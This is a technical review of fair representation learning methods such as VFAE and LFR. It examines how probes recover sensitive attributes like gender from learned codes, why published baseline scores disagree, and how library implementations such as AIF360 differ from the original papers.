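A small neural network can recover the sensitive attribute from a representation even when logistic regression fails to, as happened with Xie and colleagues' method on the Adult dataset. Two studies test VFAE with stronger classifiers of this kind, and one of them also tests LFR. Both studies train these classifiers from scratch after the encoder has been trained.

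### A moving target and a fixed one

Training a new probe matters even for methods that already contain a classifier for S. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained neural networks to predict something harmless about a tweet, such as whether it mentions another user, while an adversary tried to recover the writer's race, gender or age. The adversary's accuracy settled at about 50%, which is what guessing gives because the groups were equal in size. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets.

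| Task | Attribute | Fresh probe, no adversary in training | Fresh probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender and age, adversarial training removed less than a quarter of the probe's lead over guessing, even though the adversary seemed unable to predict either attribute. The adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, so what it has learned can be out of date. Suppose an encoder codes women as +1 and men as −1 in one round of training, then swaps the codes in the next. An adversary that had learned from the first round would misclassify everyone in the second, but a probe trained on the frozen codes from either round would make no errors on them.

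Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed all the information about the sensitive attributes. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that the adversary's predictions lost their correlation with the attributes during training, yet a logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable signal.

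### Four probes on VFAE's codes

In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer and colleagues compared their own method with VFAE and Xie and colleagues' adversarial method. They trained four probes on each method's finished codes: a logistic regression and three neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers of 64 units. The sensitive attribute was gender in Adult and age in German credit.

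| Method | Adult, task | Adult, probe | German credit, task | German credit, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 0.752 | 0.675 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| VFAE | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.720 | 0.717 |
| Adversarial method | 0.831 | 0.888 | 0.695 | 0.811 |
| Moyer and colleagues' method | 0.842 | 0.776 | 0.710 | 0.698 |

On Adult, the probe identified gender from VFAE's codes 88.2% of the time. Sinigaglia and colleagues' table repeats the figures for VFAE and the adversarial method, so it probably reports the same experiment and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

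A leak of this size would be very useful to a malicious vendor. The probe misclassifies 11.8% of people. The gap between men and women is smallest if all of those people are women, in which case the probe classifies 36% of women and all men as men. A lender that approved everyone the probe classified as a man would therefore have a discrimination score of at least 0.64, more than three times the gap in base rates.

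The German credit results provide little evidence. VFAE's probe scored slightly below the majority-class rate, and Moyer and colleagues conclude that the small dataset doesn't separate the methods. The adversarial method's codes revealed age even though its predictions of credit risk were no better than labeling everyone a good risk.

Moyer and colleagues reproduced the low accuracy that Louizos and colleagues had reported for VFAE in 2015 using a logistic regression probe, but this linear probe missed most of what a small neural network could find. The shrinking of codes described earlier may have contributed to the gap. The neural probes used batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, so small codes would have hampered them less than they would a standard logistic regression.

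They could not reproduce the low figures that Xie and colleagues reported for VFAE and the adversarial method, and suggest that they may have accidentally built a stronger probe. They had assumed that Xie and colleagues used a three-layer network, but the only probe for S that Xie and colleagues describe is logistic regression. If the published figures came from logistic regression, the two sets of results for VFAE don't conflict.

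The comparison may favor Moyer and colleagues' own method. They show each method at only one setting and don't say how strongly they weighted VFAE's MMD penalty. They also disclose that in earlier versions of their paper the adversarial baseline had failed to converge, which distorted its codes. Poor settings could have made VFAE leak more than it has to, and so made their method look better by comparison, but the VFAE codes they tested did leak. Their own method leaked too, since the probe on its codes scored ten points above the majority-class rate.

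### Eight methods and an automated search for probes

Cerrato and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They proposed no new encoder, though their earlier work had introduced three of the eight methods they tested. They used six datasets: Adult, German credit, COMPAS, a Portuguese bank's marketing records, and recent census income data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose those two states because flexible classifiers predicted race there much better than linear ones did, which makes race hard to hide.

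For each method and dataset, they split the data at random 15 times, with two thirds for training. In each split they tried 100 combinations of settings with the fairness penalty switched off and kept the one that predicted Y best. They then retrained the model with that combination at 11 values of a weight $\gamma$ in the objective

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}},$$

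from 0, where only prediction counts, to 1, where only fairness does. This came to about 225,000 model fits.

Cerrato and colleagues used automated machine learning (AutoML) to test whether the codes still revealed S. This software tries many kinds of classifier and tunes them without human help. It trained on the codes of the people in the training data and predicted S for the rest. They report 110,000 AutoML fits, or about 14 for each of the 7,920 sets of codes the design produces. With AutoML, an auditor doesn't have to guess in advance which classifier suits a code, and neither the auditor nor the designer can pick a conveniently weak one.

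The methods differed in their probe results but hardly differed in their decisions. Most showed a similar trade-off between accuracy and discrimination, and raising $\gamma$ made decisions fairer.

| Method | Kind of code | AutoML at high $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| VFAE | random | near chance |
| ICVAE (Moyer and colleagues' method) | random | near chance |
| BinaryMI | random zeros and ones | near chance |
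| DetBinaryMI | rounded, not random | near chance |
| LFR | exact vector of probabilities | well above chance |
| Adversarial classifier | exact | well above chance |
| NVP | exact | well above chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | exact | well above chance |

For the codes in the lower half of the table, the probes stayed well above chance at many or all values of $\gamma$. Cerrato and colleagues read this as confirming their theorem about networks without randomness, but two of their other results complicate that reading. A version of the adversarial classifier with ReLU activations, which the theorem doesn't cover, also failed to remove the attribute consistently. So the adversarial method has some other problem, perhaps the moving target in adversarial training. And DetBinaryMI passed without randomness, which suggests that coarse codes can be enough.

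Like VFAE, Deep Domain Confusion uses an MMD penalty, but in an ordinary network that doesn't add noise to its codes. Those codes leaked the sensitive attribute, while VFAE's did not. The methods also differ in other ways, including VFAE's decoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the penalty explains most of VFAE's result.

The LFR result applies to the full vector of K probabilities, because the software used in the experiments returns that vector. It confirms on several datasets what Louizos and colleagues found on Adult with a random forest. None of these studies tested a single prototype drawn for each person, so the result doesn't extend to that case.

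### Two pictures of VFAE

A probe recovered gender from VFAE's codes 88% of the time in 2018, but a more thorough search in 2024 recovered almost nothing. Both results can be right because "VFAE" refers to a family of models with an adjustable penalty.

The most likely reason is the strength of the penalty. Cerrato and colleagues' probes approached chance only at the higher values of $\gamma$. Moyer and colleagues' VFAE predicted income with an accuracy of 0.842, compared with 0.813 for the original, which is consistent with a weaker penalty. The same explanation fits Moyer and colleagues' own method, which leaked at a single setting in their paper but approached chance as ICVAE in the later study.

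The way each group chose its settings probably matters too. Moyer and colleagues tuned on held-out data but don't say what they optimized. If they optimized accuracy on Y, the tuning would have favored a VFAE that leaked the sensitive attribute. Cerrato and colleagues also tuned for accuracy, but then swept the penalty over its whole range regardless of the effect on accuracy. The architectures also differed. Moyer and colleagues gave every method a code of 30 numbers, while Cerrato and colleagues searched over settings and probed the second-to-last layer of each network.

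A good result at high $\gamma$ may come with a large loss of accuracy in predicting Y. At $\gamma = 1$ nothing in the objective rewards predicting Y, and a variational autoencoder can always satisfy its penalties by producing a representation that is pure noise. Cerrato and colleagues give no table of numbers, and they plot accuracy against discrimination in one set of charts and probe results against $\gamma$ in another. A reader has to match the two by the value of $\gamma$ to see how well VFAE could still predict Y when it stopped leaking the sensitive attribute.

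Noise may also explain the difference. A random draw hides more information than the mean of its distribution, and neither study reports which of the two its probes received from VFAE. A chest X-ray test in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* shows how much this can matter. Parikh and colleagues hid patients' sex while predicting edema, a build-up of fluid. One of their methods, a variational bottleneck with an MMD penalty, is closely related to VFAE.

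| Method | Settings tried | AUC for edema | Probe AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| Ordinary network, compressed codes | 3 | 0.833 | 0.554–0.803 |
| LFR | 3 | 0.834–0.836 | 0.610–0.758 |
| Variational bottleneck with MMD | 3 | 0.804–0.806 | 0.502–0.536 |

The bottleneck passed at all three settings when the probes received one random draw per image, but failed when they received the means or several draws from the same image. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to part of an image classifier's representation, likewise reports that averaging repeated noisy copies makes the attribute easier to recover.

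LFR lost almost no accuracy on the X-rays, but probes could still recover information about the sensitive attribute at every setting. Its probe scores also lie within the range that Parikh and colleagues got by compressing an ordinary network's codes with no fairness penalty. LFR may therefore hide some of this information only because it compresses each image into a few probabilities. Parikh and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory, with one training run per setting, and say it doesn't establish general limitations of any method.

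### Fair decisions from leaky codes

According to Cerrato and colleagues, LFR and the other methods that leak S still produce fair decisions because a weak classifier looks fair when S and Y are correlated.

Suppose again that 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. A classifier that identified them perfectly would have a discrimination score of 0.19. If the classifier instead misclassifies each person with probability 0.25, regardless of gender, it labels 40% of men and 30.5% of women as high earners. Its score halves to 0.095, although nobody has removed anything from the data. If a vendor later trains a better classifier on the same representation, one that is wrong only 5% of the time, the score rises to 0.171.

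This account is sound as a warning, but it can't be the whole explanation. If weak prediction were the reason for the fair decisions, the leaky methods ought to be less accurate than the others. But Cerrato and colleagues report that methods with exact codes were generally more accurate than those with random ones. On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier had the best trade-off of all eight methods, even though race could still be predicted from its codes.

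A classifier can also be weak because it is simple. The probes examined the second-to-last layer, so in an ordinary network only one layer separates the code from the decision. Such a classifier can predict Y well and still be unable to use a complicated pattern that reveals S. LFR's built-in prediction is an even clearer example, because its fairness comes from the parity term and its linear form and has little to do with accuracy. In either case, a vendor who replaces the classifier loses the protection.

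### Probe accuracy and fair outcomes

If leaky codes can give fair decisions, a probe's score may be a poor guide to outcomes. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) studies this question in recommender systems, using synthetic data and film ratings from about 6,000 MovieLens users, with gender and age as the sensitive attributes. Its models, none of which is the VFAE, encode a user's history with a variational autoencoder and recommend 40 films. One kind of fair model adds and deletes films in the history until a classifier can no longer recognise the user's group. Another trains a filter on the code against an adversary.

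Leakage was measured separately from the code and from the list of recommended films. For the list, a neural network was trained to guess the user's group, and a much simpler score was also tried. That score is the median, over the 40 films, of the share of each film's viewers who belong to the smaller group.

Strengthening the fairness objectives on the MovieLens data made the recommendation lists nearly uninformative about the sensitive attribute, with an AUC close to 0.5 for predicting it, while the codes still had an AUC of about 0.6. Removing more of the attribute from the codes beyond that point would reduce accuracy without making the recommendations fairer. Models whose codes leaked equally also produced lists that revealed different amounts about the attribute. The model that gave fairer lists for the same leakage on MovieLens gave less fair ones on synthetic data whose groups had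 more similar tastes.

Vassøy and colleagues conclude that a probe's score on the code is at best an upper limit on how far demographics can influence the output. The limit holds for the best possible probe, but theirs was a logistic regression, so a non-linear recommender could in principle use information that it missed. The list also depends on more than the code, because the system never recommends a film that the user has already rated. For example, their baseline recommends the most popular films to everybody, yet on some synthetic data its lists revealed the user's group because people had already seen their own group's favourites.

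The X-ray study by Parikh and colleagues has a similar example with ordinary predictions. They trained an adversarial network to hide sex, and a variant to hide it separately among patients with and without the condition. For edema, probes recovered sex from both with an AUC of about 0.95, but the gap in positive predictions between the sexes was 0.07 for the plain version and 0.11 for the variant. An auditor with only the probe scores would have rated the two equal and expected much larger gaps, because sex was so easy to recover.

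*Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2022), however, found that leakage and discrimination rose and fell together on Adult in every model it compared. The MovieLens results partly agree, since stronger fairness objectives reduced both. So within one method, a falling probe score is a reasonable sign that decisions are becoming fairer. But probe scores are a poor way to rank different methods, and they can't replace measuring how fair the decisions are.

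### What a failed probe proves

A probe can prove that a representation leaks the sensitive attribute, but its failure is much weaker evidence that there is no leak. McNamara and colleagues made this criticism of the early methods, including LFR, whose evidence was only that a particular learner had not produced unfair results.

A linear probe may miss information about the sensitive attribute that a non-linear probe can recover. In the X-ray study, one method expanded the codes into random cosine features and then erased everything about sex that a linear formula could use. Linear probes on the result performed near chance, but non-linear probes reached an AUC between 0.83 and 0.91.

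A more flexible probe isn't always stronger. Vassøy and colleagues built toy examples with a few columns of noise added for each item. Averaging some of the inputs would have given an AUC of about 0.6, but their neural networks often failed to get above 0.5. A network that overfits its training data classifies new people almost at random, so its score looks the same as it would if the sensitive attribute had been removed. Vassøy and colleagues advise trusting whichever probe scores highest, however simple it is.

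They also suspect that some published scores of 0.5 come from testing on users whose data the encoder had already seen. An encoder can learn to hide the sensitive attribute for those users without learning to hide it for others. Elazar and Goldberg's results are consistent with this, since the accuracy of their probe for race rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never processed.

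The score can mislead as well. If a share $p$ of people belong to group 1, then for any yes-or-no rule

$$\text{Cov}(\hat Y, S) = p\,(1-p)\,\big[P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 1) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 0)\big].$$

Luo and colleagues use this link to define their adversary. The rule that discriminates most has the largest covariance with S, but it need not be the most accurate. In the earlier Adult example, the probe that always predicts "man" has zero covariance with gender, even though the code contains information about gender.

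Finally, a probe can miss a real leak when the test set is small. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, a probe with a true accuracy of 56% will still score 50% or less on about one in 20 test sets of 200 people. Parikh and colleagues guard against this by passing a model only if the upper end of a confidence interval for the probe's AUC is at most 0.55. When they applied this rule to predicted risks instead of codes, three models for edema passed and three for an enlarged heart failed, although the probe's AUC was between 0.51 and 0.52 for all six. The intervals for the enlarged heart models were slightly wider.

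If a probe fails to recover the sensitive attribute, a vendor with similar software, a similar amount of data and the same single draw of each person's representation is unlikely to do much better. By that standard, the AutoML results for VFAE at high penalties are much stronger evidence of removal than the 2015 logistic regression, but they apply only to the settings and kind of release that Cerrato and colleagues tested.

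## Why published scores for the same baseline disagree

Published probe scores for VFAE on the Adult data range from 0.67, which is no better than guessing, to 0.88. Some of this spread reflects real differences between models, because VFAE's penalty is adjustable. The rest comes from how researchers described their data, reused one another's figures and programmed the methods.

### Swapped attributes

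Zemel et al. hid gender in Adult and age in German credit, but Louizos et al. named age as the attribute for Adult and gender for German credit. Xie et al. and Jaiswal et al. repeated the reversal. In a footnote to *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer et al. point out that some papers give age as the attribute for Adult while citing Zemel et al.'s procedure, which specifies gender.

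The majority-class rates help show which column each research group actually hid. About 67.5% of the people in Adult are men. In German credit, 81% of the customers are over 25, the usual age cut-off, and about 69% are men on the usual reading of the column that combines sex and marital status.

| Paper | Adult, attribute named | Adult, rate | German credit, attribute named | German credit, rate |
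|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louizos and colleagues | age | not printed | gender | about 0.8, from a chart |
| Moyer and colleagues | gender | 0.675 | age | 0.725 |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | age | 0.67 | gender | 0.8 |
| Sinigaglia and colleagues | gender | 0.675 | gender in the text, age in the appendix | 0.70 |

Jaiswal and colleagues' rates fit gender in Adult and age in German credit, the opposite of what they wrote. The same is true of Louizos and colleagues, whose plot of the Adult codes colours men and women differently. The rate alone doesn't prove that the attribute in Adult was gender, because an age cut-off near 30 would also put roughly two thirds of the dataset in one group, but neither paper mentions such a cut-off. Most likely, Louizos and colleagues mixed up the two attributes when they described their data, and later researchers copied the description. Another mistake seems to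 have spread in the same way. Adult records yearly income, but Louizos and colleagues describe the task as predicting whether an account holder has over $50,000 in the account, and Moyer and colleagues and Jaiswal and colleagues describe it as predicting savings.

Moyer and colleagues name age as the sensitive attribute for German credit, but their own rate of 0.725 is well below 0.81, the share of customers over 25. If their test set had 200 people, as the rounding of their figures suggests, only about one random split in a thousand would contain so few customers over 25. A test set with 72.5% men would not be unusual. They may have cut age at a different point, used an unusual split or removed gender instead of age, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

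Sinigaglia and colleagues' German credit results fit gender better than age as the sensitive attribute. Probes on their two methods score 69.0%, which is the share of men, whereas always predicting "over 25" would score 81%. They report guessing rates of 69.0% for the task and 70.0% for the probe, but these may be swapped, because the actual rates are 70% for credit risk and 69% for gender. They also write that Moyer and colleagues hid gender, although Moyer and colleagues' own paper names age. Their table may therefore compare scores for two different attributes.

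The meaning of a score depends on the sensitive attribute. On German credit, a probe accuracy of 0.72 shows a small leak if the attribute is gender. If the attribute is age, the same accuracy is nine points worse than always guessing the majority group, which suggests that the probe was badly trained.

### Reused scores

Sinigaglia and colleagues (2025) appear to have taken their baseline scores from earlier papers. For VFAE on German credit, they list a task accuracy of 72.0% and a probe accuracy of 71.7%, the same figures that Moyer and colleagues reported in 2018. The rows for the adversarial method and for Moyer and colleagues' own method also match to the last digit, on both German credit and Adult. Sinigaglia and colleagues write that they compare their approach with existing methods "using the same experimental setup", which could mean that they reran the baselines. But in the paper's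 checklist, they explain that their tables have no error bars because the other approaches didn't report any, which makes sense only if they didn't rerun them.

Jaiswal and colleagues also quote earlier results, as they acknowledge, in the rows without a standard deviation. Their scores for the adversarial method, 0.83 and 0.89 on Adult and 0.70 and 0.81 on German credit, are Moyer and colleagues' figures, rounded. The 0.89 comes from the 2018 probes, though a reader could easily mistake it for a result of the two-layer probe that Jaiswal and colleagues trained for the neighbouring rows. Because the adversarial method's scores in three papers come from one experiment, the three tables don't confirm one another.

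Quoting a published score avoids the risk of running a badly tuned copy of someone else's method, and it is reasonable when the conditions match. They didn't match for the German credit dataset, where all three papers report the same probe score for the adversarial method but compare it with different guessing rates.

| Paper | Probe on the adversarial method | Guessing rate | Lead over guessing |
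|---|---|---|---|
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.811 | 0.725 | 8.6 points |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1 point |
| Sinigaglia and colleagues | 0.811 | 0.70 | 11.1 points |

The same codes appear to leak the sensitive attribute in the first and third rows but not in the second. The first row should be the most reliable, because its score and guessing rate come from the same experiment. But 0.811 is almost exactly what a probe would score on the full dataset by labelling everyone "over 25", so the doubt about Moyer and colleagues' attribute applies to this leak too.

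A mismatch between probes can also be harmless. For the photographs of faces, Jaiswal and colleagues quote a probe accuracy of 0.57 for VFAE, which is the logistic regression result from 2015, while the 0.20 for their own method comes from a two-layer neural network. A stronger probe would probably score at least as high on VFAE's codes, so the mismatch is unlikely to have exaggerated their method's lead.

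Anyone who copies a score should also say which version of the paper it came from. Moyer et al. corrected a bug in their evaluation code and an error in an approximation after two colleagues found them.

Rerunning a baseline isn't always safer than copying its published score. Moyer and colleagues' method had a task accuracy of 0.842 and a probe accuracy of 0.776 on Adult in 2018. Jaiswal and colleagues, who include Moyer, ran it five times for their 2020 paper and got 0.69 and 0.68. A task accuracy of 0.69 is six points worse than predicting a low income for everybody. The method lost 15 points of task accuracy even though one of its designers co-wrote the second paper, so a poor score that other researchers report for VFAE or LFR is weak evidence about the method itself.

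### What the LFR software returns

Many researchers use a library implementation of LFR rather than writing their own. The best known is in AIF360, which Cerrato and colleagues used. They read the 2013 paper as describing a random assignment of each person to a prototype, but found that AIF360 returns continuous codes that are always the same for the same people. This is easy to miss because the AIF360 documentation describes one setting as a "seed to make predict repeatable", which suggests that encoding involves a random draw.

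AIF360 also uses rebuilt records as its codes instead of the K probabilities. It computes the probabilities, uses them to average the prototypes, and replaces each person's original features with the result, $\hat x_n = \sum_k M_{nk}v_k$. The new table has the same columns as the old one, which is convenient for a vendor, but it protects no better than the vector of probabilities, because the probabilities can usually be recovered from it. In the earlier example of the university applicant, the rebuilt economics mark is 0.652. The weak prototype's mark is 0.2 and the strong one's is 0.9, so the rebuilt mark lies 65% of the way between them, which is her probability for the strong prototype. With more prototypes, recovering the probabilities means solving a set of equations, which works unless one prototype is an exact weighted combination of the others. Cerrato and colleagues' finding that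 LFR leaks therefore holds for the vector as well as for the rebuilt records they tested.

Recent versions of AIF360's code also leave out the feature weights, including the separate weights for each group. The encoder can then process a new applicant without treating the groups differently, but it loses the part of LFR that was meant to handle the inversion problem. The result also depends on how the researcher scales the columns, because without learned weights, a column measured in thousands of dollars counts far more towards distance than one that is 0 or 1.

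When AIF360 transforms a dataset with LFR, it replaces the labels with LFR's own predictions, marking a person as positive if the predicted probability exceeds a threshold (0.5 by default). A classifier trained on the transformed data therefore learns to predict LFR's output instead of the real outcome. If LFR's predictions are right for 80% of people and the classifier reproduces them perfectly, it scores 100% against the transformed labels and 80% against the true ones. Two researchers with the same model could report very different accuracies, depending on which labels they test against.

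The threshold can also produce a degenerate result. About 25% of the people in Adult have high incomes. If a strong parity penalty pushes everyone's predicted probability towards 0.25, nobody exceeds 0.5 and the software labels everyone a low earner. A classifier trained on these labels has perfect parity and an accuracy of about 75%, so a table of results would show LFR as very fair but useless for predicting income. A lower threshold would label some people high earners.

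Default settings also differ. Lale, another Python library, wraps AIF360's LFR but swaps the default weights for parity and prediction.

| Source of the settings | Prototypes | Reconstruction, $A_x$ | Prediction, $A_y$ | Parity, $A_z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zemel and colleagues | 10 to 30 | 0.01 | 0.1 to 10 | 0, or 0.1 to 10 |
| AIF360 default | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 50 |
| Lale default | 5 | 0.01 | 50 | 1 |

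AIF360's defaults weight parity, relative to prediction, 2,500 times as heavily as Lale's do. Two researchers who both report "LFR with default settings" could therefore have trained one model mostly for fairness and the other mostly for accuracy. The defaults are harder to compare with the 2013 values because programs may scale the terms of the loss differently, but both libraries default to half the smallest number of prototypes that Zemel and colleagues tried.

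AIF360 has a second version of LFR, written to work with the scikit-learn library. By default, it stops after 200 optimisation steps, which may be too early for a method that gets stuck easily. Both AIF360 versions and the LFR module in FairDiverse, a library for fair search and recommendation, are based on code published on GitHub by the user zjelveh. If their results agree, it may only be because they share this code.

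Documentation doesn't always clear this up. Defrance and colleagues' information sheet for LFR, as implemented in AIF360 version 0.6.1, correctly lists the method as limited to a binary attribute and as letting users adjust how strongly it enforces fairness. But it classifies LFR as adversarial learning, although LFR has no adversary. It also describes the output as a probability distribution in a new space, which is true of the 2013 paper but not of the table that the software returns. This matters more than it would in a survey because the sheet is supposed to document a particular implementation.

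### No standard VFAE

Defrance and colleagues examined the documentation of 20 methods from five fairness toolkits. The methods include LFR but not VFAE, so researchers who want VFAE as a baseline generally have to write or adapt an implementation. They also have to work around the missing kernel width and the inconsistent formula noted earlier.

The size of the VFAE's encoders is also open to interpretation. Louizos and colleagues used encoders with one hidden layer. Moyer and colleagues call this a single-layer encoder, while Jaiswal and colleagues describe their own two-layer encoders as similar to the VFAE's. Both descriptions may refer to the same network, since one hidden layer needs two sets of weights, but a programmer who took "single layer" literally would build an encoder that can compute only weighted sums. Moyer and colleagues also shortened the codes from 50 numbers to 30 and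 used batches of 128 people instead of 100. These changes are reasonable, but both can affect how much the codes leak about the sensitive attribute.

### Two scores for VFAE on Adult

These differences make it possible to compare the two extreme scores for VFAE on Adult.

| | Jaiswal and colleagues | Moyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on gender | 0.67 | 0.882 |
| Guessing rate for gender | 0.67 | 0.675 |
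| Accuracy on income | 0.76 | 0.842 |
| Probe | two-layer neural network | logistic regression and networks with one to three hidden layers |
| Runs | five | not stated |
| How they tuned VFAE | not described | on validation data, by an unstated measure |
| Weight on the MMD penalty | not stated | not stated |

The attribute is almost certainly the same, despite the label "age" in the first paper, so the choice of attribute doesn't explain the gap. A weak probe probably isn't the main reason either, because Jaiswal and colleagues also used a neural network.

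Accuracy on income explains much more. As noted earlier, Jaiswal and colleagues' VFAE had learned almost nothing about income, and a simple calculation shows how far this alone could lower the probe's score. Take Moyer and colleagues' leaky VFAE and blank out the codes of 91% of people, chosen at random. For those people, a classifier can only guess, which is right 75.2% of the time for income and 67.5% of the time for gender. The overall accuracies become

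$$0.09 \times 0.842 + 0.91 \times 0.752 \approx 0.76 \quad\text{for income,}$$

$$0.09 \times 0.882 + 0.91 \times 0.675 \approx 0.69 \quad\text{for gender.}$$

Blanking codes at random destroys information about gender and income alike, yet it reproduces Jaiswal and colleagues' accuracy on income and about nine tenths of the gap between the two probe scores. Their 0.67 is therefore poor evidence that VFAE can hide gender selectively.

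The same calculation gives a minimum standard for any method. Mixing a growing proportion of blanks into an ordinary encoding moves its accuracy on Y and its probe score along a straight line down to the two guessing rates. A method that hides S selectively should have a lower probe score than this mixture at the same accuracy on Y. Most published tables don't include enough figures to check whether a method meets this standard.

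### What a fair comparison must state

A reader needs the following details to tell whether two scores for LFR or VFAE can be compared:

- **The attribute.** This means the column and any cut-off, such as "age, over 25", because the name of the attribute has proved unreliable.
- **The split.** The size of the test set matters most for German credit, where a few customers can move a score by several points. Results over several random splits show how much of a lead is luck.
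- **The majority-class rates.** Researchers should compute them for both S and Y on the test set they used. Copied scores should keep their original rates.
- **The probe.** Every method's codes should face the same probes, trained afresh after the encoder is finished. The probes' scores on the original features show whether they are strong enough to find S at all.
- **The tuning budget.** Each method should get the same number of attempts, and the paper should name the score that decided between them.
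- **What the vendor receives.** For LFR this could be a drawn prototype, the vector of probabilities or a rebuilt record, and for VFAE a random draw or the mean. With AIF360, the paper should also say whether the classifier learned from the true labels or from LFR's.
- **Results over a range of penalty weights.** Accuracy on Y and the probe's score belong on the same chart, so that readers can compare methods at equal accuracy.

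Cerrato and colleagues come closest to this standard, though they plot accuracy and leakage in separate charts. They also published the chosen settings and the results for each split. Their experiments took about a week on four computers without graphics processors, averaging three and a half hours for each combination of method and dataset. Computing time is therefore a poor reason to test a baseline at only one setting on tables of this size.
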